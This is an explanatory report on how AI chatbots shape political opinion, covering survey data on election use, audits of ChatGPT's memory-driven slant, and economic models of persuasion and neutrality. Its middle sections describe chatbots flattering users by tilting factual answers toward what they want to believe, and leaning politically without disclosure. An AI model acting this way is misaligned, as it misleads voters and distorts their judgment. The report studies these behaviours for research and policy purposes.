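Survey estimates of how many American adults use AI for election information vary widely. In October 2026, 8% told the Pew Research Center that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, and most of them had looked for information about candidates or issues (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton, cites a report from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center that puts the share of adults who have used AI for election-related information at 40%.

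Estimates of how many Americans get news from chatbots can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* describes a 2025 survey that asked how often people get news from chatbots. Only 9% answered "often" or "sometimes", but another 16% answered "rarely", for a total of 25%. In February 2026, Pew instead asked chatbot users a yes-or-no question about whether they ever get news this way. Those who said yes made up 13% of adults, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026*. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that the practice has become more common since 2025, so the figure is apparently lower because people who rarely get news from chatbots say no when "rarely" isn't an option.

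Estimates also depend on whether a survey asks about politics in general or only about that year's candidates. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in April that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a May survey of registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, found that 15% planned to use chatbots to learn about candidates.

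The Carter Center's 40% is hard to explain by chatbot use alone. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots at all, so about four in five of these users would have had to ask about elections. Chatbot use may have grown since then, but the 40% probably also covers a longer period or more kinds of AI. In the same Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, where a voter can read an AI's account of a tax proposal without opening a chatbot.

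In Britain, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that in the week before the 2024 general election, 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice. They made up 32% of chatbot users, about twice the share implied by Pew's figures (8 ÷ 49 = 16%). In the British survey, a question about hospital funding or income tax could count as relevant to someone's vote, while an American who asked a chatbot the same question might not think of it as election information.

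### What share of conversations are political?

Companies can count conversations instead of asking people to remember them. These figures also depend on the definition:

| Conversations in 2026 | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, April and May | Politics or public records as the main subject | about 0.5% |
| Claude, one week in September | Touches on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
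| Claude, one week in September | Specifically about elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Claude, one week in September | Asks whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Claude, Election Day | Touches on politics | about 10% |
| Claude, Election Day | Specifically about elections or voting | more than 5% |
| The UBI experiment, August and September | The midterm elections | 0.7% |

All the figures are for the United States. The first comes from *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses data that Anthropic released. The September figures come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations. The Election Day figures come from Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

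The September share of 5.75% uses a broader definition of political conversations than the spring share of 0.5%, which covers only conversations mainly about politics. The difference therefore doesn't mean that political conversations became ten times as common over the summer. For example, a request to edit a school essay on immigration could count as political in September, but in spring its main subject would have been homework.

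Conversations about elections or voting became roughly ten times as common on Election Day. The increase is real, because Anthropic applied much the same categories as in September. Primaries had a much smaller effect, raising the share of political conversations by about 20% in eight states that voted in May, compared with states that voted later.

A small share of conversations can still involve many people. Suppose someone has ten conversations a week, and each has a 0.51% chance of being about an election. The chance of at least one such conversation in eight weeks is:

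1 − 0.9949⁸⁰ ≈ 34%

Some people ask about elections repeatedly and many never do, so the share of users who ask at least once should be lower than calculated. But the calculation shows how 0.51% of conversations is compatible with the 8% of adults in Pew's survey.

People who discuss politics with chatbots mostly want information. In the spring data, only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In September, only about 25 of the 250,000 conversations included a request for voting advice. However, Anthropic found that users asked for help choosing far more often when the topic was a judicial race or ballot measure. Few voters have firm opinions on these, and the same was true of the Massachusetts proposal on which a chatbot had an unusually large effect.

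Counting only political conversations probably understates how often a chatbot could express an economic slant. In the UBI experiment, 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems and another 4.5% were about everyday money and work. A user who asks whether to join the union at a new job may not be thinking about politics, but the answer can still favor one side.

Claude's users may also be unusual. In February, only 6% of American adults used Claude, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT.

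### What ChatGPT remembers about its users

Two people who ask ChatGPT the same question may get different answers because it draws on their earlier conversations. Most audits miss this because they use the API or a new account. The Algorithms+Elections Project instead tested the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterms. The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

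Each participant installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT through their own account. Some were about the economy, such as how tariffs had affected the country or whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated the answers from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

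The researchers asked each question twice with memory and twice without it, because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same. Suppose the two answers with memory score −1.0 and −0.8, and the two without it score −0.7 and −0.5. An answer with memory differs from one without it by 0.3 points on average, while two answers with the same setting differ by 0.2. The effect of memory is the difference between these two figures, 0.1 points.

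The researchers found that turning memory on changed the slant of an answer by 0.12 SD more than chance variation did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 SD toward the user's own party. Nobody had told ChatGPT which party that was, so it must have relied on hints in earlier conversations.

The 0.10 SD is based on the spread of ChatGPT's answers, not of people's opinions, so it can't be compared with the 0.034 in the UBI experiment. The audit did not test whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

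Some individual answers changed much more than the average. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the rating went from 0 to −3, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. Most of the change seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, while their tone and sources were about the same.

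These results are preliminary, and the researchers expect some numbers to change. Language models rated the slant of the answers, and they have been unreliable at this in other studies. But a model that rates every answer as further left than it is would make the same error with memory on and off, so the comparison between the two settings is more trustworthy than any single rating. The audit may also understate the total effect of personalization, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even when memory is off.

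Explicit political statements have had much larger effects. Törnberg and Schimmel, for example, moved six models to the Republican side with a single sentence. Real users seldom announce their party this way, and the hints of their politics in ordinary conversations seem to influence the models much less.

### Does personalization cancel a shared slant?

If a chatbot leans left in general, the effect of memory in the Princeton audit looks too small to correct this for conservatives. An SD of slant was about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale, so the average shift toward a user's own party, about a tenth of an SD, was about 0.08 points. Suppose that, without memory, a chatbot's answers on taxes average −0.5 for everyone. With memory, they would average −0.58 for Democrats and −0.42 for Republicans, so both groups would still get answers that lean left by similar amounts.

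The small difference would also reduce the chatbot's influence across party lines, because Republicans would read slightly weaker versions of arguments that might have persuaded them, while Democrats would read slightly stronger versions of arguments many already accept. Personalization could become more important if companies give chatbots longer memories or more users mention their politics.

In the UBI experiment, the chatbot pushed supporters one way and opponents the other, so its effects on overall support for the policy partly offset each other. A slant that pushed all users in the same direction would not be offset this way, so it would matter for [elections and public debate](#what-widespread-influence-would-mean-for-democracy) even if its effect on each person were small. No field experiment has yet measured that effect for a chatbot whose slant came from its training.

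## What widespread influence would mean for democracy

Economists have built formal models of what might happen if AI influenced the opinions of a whole electorate. They make assumptions about what people and AI systems aim for, then work out the consequences. This method can show that a danger follows from the assumptions, but not how large the danger is in practice.

### An adviser that tries to please

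Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model a person who asks an AI for political advice. The AI has better information than the person about a fact that affects the person's interests, such as how much unions raise wages. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the person feels. The person's belief about the fact and political preference make some answers more welcome than others.

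The AI therefore has an incentive to tilt its answers toward what the person would like to believe. This tilt also makes its answers less responsive to the truth. In an invented example, an AI tells a union supporter that unions raise wages by 13% when the true figure is 10%, and by 11% when the true figure is 5%. Its answer falls by only 2 points when the true figure falls by 5.

A sophisticated user who knows this pattern can correct for it, but still learns less. Suppose the AI's answers also contain random errors of about 2 points. The answer changes by only 0.4 points for each 1-point change in the true figure, so working backward to the truth turns a 2-point error into a 5-point error (2 ÷ 0.4). A naive user believes the 13%, while a naive opponent of unions believes a number that is too low, so the two disagree about facts as well as values. Egorov and Sonin find that this can polarize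 and radicalize people.

In the model, people who already know more get more informative and less slanted advice. The distortion matters least when people already believe what they would like to be true, which contradicts the usual worry about echo chambers. This may be because the AI gains little by flattering someone already convinced. The distortion matters more for a union supporter who suspects that unions do little for wages.

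Some evidence supports the assumption that AI caters to users. Cheng et al. (2026) found that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that flattering answers made users more eager to come back. In *AI Pandering*, simulated users hinted at their politics while discussing immigration, election integrity and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

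But the broadest experiment so far found that chatbots reduced disagreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions from a set of 30 tasks, including ones on redistribution and public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it, yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than they would have without it. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% had expected people to move further apart.

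A version instructed to flatter users more brought people together less, but did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot did. Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users who expect flattery fully correct for it, so only unexpected flattery does harm. The experiment is also consistent with Egorov and Sonin's model, in which even users who expect flattery lose information.

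### Cheaper persuasion and a divided public

An AI that tries to please its users pushes union supporters and opponents in different directions. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, considers a ruling elite that uses AI to move the whole public's opinion where it wants. The elite needs majority support for its policy, can pay to change opinion, and doesn't know which policy it will want next year. Doubling a shift in opinion more than doubles its cost.

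Suppose the cost is the square of the number of percentage points moved. A policy has 70% support, and there is a 50% chance that the elite will want to reverse it next year, which would mean moving opinion by 20 points to reach an even split. Assume that getting its way is worth that price. The expected costs are:

- wait until next year: 0.5 × 20² = 200
- move support to 63% now, and the rest later if necessary: 7² + 0.5 × 13² = 133.5

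A public near an even split is cheap to steer, so a lone elite saves money by moving opinion toward 50%, even when that weakens support for a policy it currently favors. It never pushes opinion away from 50%, and cheaper persuasion brings opinion there faster.

If a rival may take power next, the elite may prefer to build a majority too large for the rival to overturn, because a divided public is easy for the rival to steer too. In Kunievsky's simulations, this works only while persuasion takes considerable resources. When it takes very few, no majority is safe and opinion again moves toward an even split.

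"Polarization" here means only that the public is evenly divided, not that the two sides are far apart or hate each other. The model also assumes that the elite can buy whatever shift it wants. In the field experiment on universal basic income, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, which suggests that hidden persuasion is not yet that effective.

### Chatbots that learn from the people they influence

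People repeat what chatbots tell them, and developers then train new models on what people write. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this loop using a model in which people repeatedly average their estimates of a fact with their contacts' estimates. Everyone starts with an equally good clue, so the best group estimate gives every clue equal weight.

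Segregation distorts the estimate even without AI. Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority, and two people from the same group are four times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. In the model, the ratio of the majority's influence to the minority's is then:

2 × (4 × 2 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) = 3

The majority has 67% of the clues but 75% of the influence. An AI that learns mostly from the majority makes this imbalance worse. With groups of these sizes, the AI always makes the final estimate less accurate if the majority supplies more than 80% of its training weight. Giving the minority extra weight helps only when segregation is moderate.

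The effect also depends on how quickly developers update the AI. If they update it quickly, it learns from opinions it has just shaped, and almost no choice of training weights reliably improves on having no AI. With slower updates, some choices do. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that specialized local sources always help, while replacing them with one global AI makes knowledge worse on at least one topic. Their model covers factual questions, such as how many jobs a minimum wage eliminates, and has no benchmark for questions of value, such as how much power workers ought to have.

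Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, derive a condition under which such a loop locks a population into a false belief:

number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means giving another's view the same weight as one's own. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 on both sides is enough to meet the condition for lock-in. Lock-in would seem almost inevitable for a popular chatbot if the AI's trust in each user stayed fixed as users were added, but a developer who averages feedback from more users gives each one less weight. If the AI's trust in each user is 1 divided by the number of users, the condition holds only if people trust the AI more than themselves.

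Evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 conversations from a site that gave free access to ChatGPT's models. The moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less varied over time among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5 users. Variety tended to begin falling faster when a new version arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. But when the researchers followed individual heavy users, only two of six measures showed a significant decline.

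### Why a shared slant matters

A slant can also affect a whole electorate without any feedback, if enough people get it from the same source. Suppose voters take advice from many people whose slants are independent, equally likely to go left or right, and typically 10 points in size. The typical size of the average slant is:

10 ÷ √(number of advisers)

If 100 advisers each have a slant of 10 points, independently in either direction, their average slant is typically about 1 point because most of the slants cancel. If all 100 repeat the same chatbot, the average stays at 10 points.

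Different chatbots are not fully independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds that the models' errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. If political slants correlated at 0.78, the average for three chatbots would be:

10 × √(0.78 + 0.22 ÷ 3) ≈ 9.2 points

Three independent advisers would have an average slant of 5.8 points. With chatbots whose slants have a correlation of 0.78, the average would not fall below 8.8 points, however many were consulted. But the 0.78 figure comes from forecasting errors, and political slants could be more or less correlated.

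Human advisers are not independent either, since they read the same newspapers and work for the same employers. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement to expect from independent models. Chatbots may also agree on a claim, such as that union members earn more, because the claim is true. The calculation applies only to agreement that comes from a shared slant.

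### How many votes could a slant change?

The effect on an election depends on how many people ask chatbots about politics (reach), how many of them see a slanted answer on the issue (exposure), and how many of those change their vote (effect). The table applies three sets of assumptions to a referendum on a wealth tax with 100 million voters:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
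| Reach: voters who ask a chatbot about politics | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Exposure: share of those who get a slanted answer about the tax | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Effect: net share of those who switch to "yes" | 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
| **Votes switched** | **5,000** | **100,000** | **800,000** |
| **Change in the margin, in percentage points** | **0.01** | **0.2** | **1.6** |

Each switched vote changes the margin by two, since one side loses a vote and the other gains it. The middle figure for reach matches a survey cited in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, in which one in five Americans said they ask ChatGPT about politics. The exposure figures are guesses. Experiments on unsteered models rule out neither effects of this size nor zero effect.

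Under the middle assumptions, the slant would change the result of a referendum only if the vote were very close. The table's estimates also depend on every slanted answer favoring the tax. If half the users had a chatbot that leaned equally far the other way, the expected change in the margin would be zero, though the chatbots would still have changed many people's votes.

### Hidden influence and people's own judgment

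One objection to slanted chatbots is that they influence people without their knowledge, though influence itself is not the problem. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, notes that democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep authority. Ideally, people weigh the evidence for several views and accept the better argument. To do this, they need reliable information about many positions.

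A reasonable test is whether someone would keep a new opinion after learning how the chatbot chose its arguments. Someone persuaded to support unions by accurate wage figures probably would, but might not if they later found out that the chatbot had left out strikes and membership dues.

Chatbots can improve people's judgment by this test. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) randomly gave California voters either a chatbot or an ordinary digital guide to ballot measures. The chatbot helped them answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident, with no clear effect on which way they voted. In Britain, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots taught people about as much as searching the web did. But a chatbot can still favor one side by choosing which true facts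 to present.

The effect on democracy also depends on how people use chatbots. LSE's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes work by Chris Anderson and Elena Pro on when AI supports or replaces citizens' judgment. Voters hand a chatbot much of the decision on a wealth tax when they ask it how to vote instead of asking for the arguments.

Newspapers, unions, employers and teachers have long shaped opinion, but research on older media suggests that their influence was limited. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, explains that sociologists since the 1950s have found mostly indirect effects, in which people are influenced by friends and colleagues who follow the news. These findings weaken the claim that chatbots will simply dictate opinion.

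This defense is weaker for slants that nobody discloses. A union newsletter has the union's name on it, and workers know that their employer has an interest in the subject. Chatbot users get no such warning, and even the developer may not know which way the chatbot leans. Hidden slants existed before chatbots, though. A child may not notice a teacher's politics, and newspapers don't list the stories they left out.

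### Power over a billion users

Conlon and Schwardmann cite a figure of 1 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, an audience few newspaper owners have reached. Rivals can read a newspaper's editorials and answer them, but they don't see the millions of private conversations a developer can change with one update. This is a large inequality of power even if the developer never uses it deliberately.

However, chatbots can reach many people without controlling their opinions. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* argues that most people will still follow little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce. The paper's greater concern is governments that control AI development and build their preferred narratives into the technology.

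Users can also switch to another chatbot, and some lean differently. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports a Financial Times analysis in which Grok pulled users toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them about equally far toward the center-left. Someone who switched from GPT to Gemini would therefore notice little change in political slant.

Switching to another company's chatbot sometimes makes no difference. Stanford FSI describes an experiment before Japan's February 2026 election in which five models from three companies overwhelmingly told voters with left-leaning views to support the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could find. If they are right, competing companies' chatbots can give the same advice because they rely on the same sources.

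Competition could also reward flattery over balance. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew it within days. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Cheng et al. found that flattery made people want to keep using a model, perhaps because their participants were discussing personal conflicts and wanted to hear that they were right.

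### Would everyone end up agreeing?

If a population relies on a few chatbots, its opinions might become less varied. The Financial Times found that all the major chatbots pulled people toward moderate views, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that theirs brought opposing sides closer together. *AI Pandering*, however, suggests that chatbots tell different people different things. Both could happen if a chatbot shifts its answers partway toward each user's view but stays more moderate than the user.

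Whether agreement is harmful depends on where it comes from. On questions with a correct answer, Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the agreement came from learning. It is good for voters to converge on the right figure for how much union members earn, but if they converge on how much power unions should have, they might just be adopting the chatbot's priorities.

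Agreement can also be harmful when the shared view is mostly right. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who studied decision-makers such as employers choosing among applicants. Each may do best by adopting the same scoring rule, but then they all make the same mistakes, and society can be worse off than if they had made less accurate judgments independently. Voters who all consult the best available chatbot could face the same problem.

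### Four ways to be neutral about unions

A neutral chatbot would avoid most of these problems, but people mean different things by neutrality. For example, a user in an imaginary country might ask a chatbot, "Should the law give unions more power?" One of the country's two main parties wants stronger unions and the other wants weaker ones. Most citizens want slightly stronger unions. Economists agree that unions raise their members' wages but disagree about the effect on jobs.

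| Meaning of neutrality | The chatbot's answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Balance between the parties | Gives both parties' cases equal space | Treats a weak claim as equal to a strong one if a party makes it |
| The median citizen | Favors slightly stronger unions | Takes a side, and would change it whenever the majority did |
| Expert consensus | Says that wages rise and the effect on jobs is uncertain | Cannot say whose interests should count for more |
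| Refusal | Declines to answer | Leaves the user with less information |

These definitions conflict even on narrower questions. If one party denies that unions raise members' wages, a chatbot that balances the parties must present the denial as a serious view, while one that follows experts must reject it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) counts such false equivalence as a failure of neutrality. Its standards come from interviews with senior experts, vary with the kind of question, and lead only to a verdict of "approximate neutrality."

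Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose asking people on both sides of an issue what they think of a chatbot's answer. They define the most neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally, chosen from the answers where raising one side's approval would mean lowering the other's. A refusal may favor neither side, but it can fail this test if both would prefer an informative answer.

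The study measured approval of AI answers among 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, including unions, the minimum wage and taxes on the wealthy. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT 5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among people on the more liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. When the model wrote a short paragraph for each side, the scores were 0.69 and 0.68. Answers that took people's own side scored only slightly higher, at about 0.75, so a developer loses little approval on average by giving balanced answers. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26%.

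People's views on unions were also nearly unrelated to their position on the general liberal–conservative axis. A chatbot that satisfied Democrats and Republicans equally could therefore still favor one side of the dispute over unions.

### Impossible, but a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no chatbot can be completely neutral. A moderate answer is also a political position, and silence tends to help whoever is already stronger. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to form a union, for example, the employer keeps the advantage. Training data and human ratings also carry biases. Because answers are partly random, a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

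The argument rules out perfect neutrality but not useful standards. Anthropic's test of paired requests, for example, doesn't require finding a neutral point on the political spectrum. Fisher and colleagues accept this and quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality "can be a matter of degree."

Researchers have described eight ways to approximate political neutrality, some of which conflict. A chatbot could give every user the same answer, which is consistent but spreads any slant to everyone. It could instead reflect each user's politics, which respects their preferences but may reinforce their biases. It could present every reasonable view, but then someone must decide which views are reasonable. It could also refuse to answer, which can be fair in a single conversation but unfair overall if the chatbot refuses one side's requests more often.

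### Disclosure, audits and a choice of viewpoints

Publishing training data would help researchers more than users, who can't read trillions of tokens. Even with open data, researchers have struggled to show which text caused a lean. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that would list a system's economic and social leanings separately, along with likely sources of bias, for different countries and languages. A label would be easier to use than the data, but in the city budget experiment, recognizing a slant did little to protect people from it.

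Outside audits can find slants that a developer missed or did not disclose. Badouard reports that French and European regulators are hiring data specialists to develop new methods, with France's presidential election due in April 2027. Auditing methods are still immature. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers tracking chatbots' answers for an American project thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

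Egorov and Sonin's model suggests a better way to audit chatbots. An auditor can't change how much unions raise wages, but can vary what a simulated user hopes is true separately from what the user believes. Two simulated users could hope that unions raise wages, with one believing that they do and the other doubting it. Two more could hope that unions don't raise wages, again with one believing this and the other doubting it. The model shows how to estimate how closely the AI's answers follow the truth by comparing its answers to these users. An audit that changes only the user's party can't separate the effects of hopes and beliefs, because people in the same party tend to share both.

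If voters could choose among chatbots with different slants, the chatbots' effects on an election could partly cancel out, even if each voter used only one. The chatbots would need different sources as well as different brand names, as the Japanese experiment showed. Such a choice would do less for individual voters, who could pick a chatbot that agrees with them and never hear the other side. Fisher and colleagues point out that users would also need to know each chatbot's slant, which companies seldom disclose.

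Governments could support these remedies by requiring disclosure or encouraging competition. Requiring neutral chatbots would be harder, at least in the United States, where the First Amendment also protects companies' speech. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a neutral answer about unions, which would give the government some of the power over public opinion that critics don't want companies to have.
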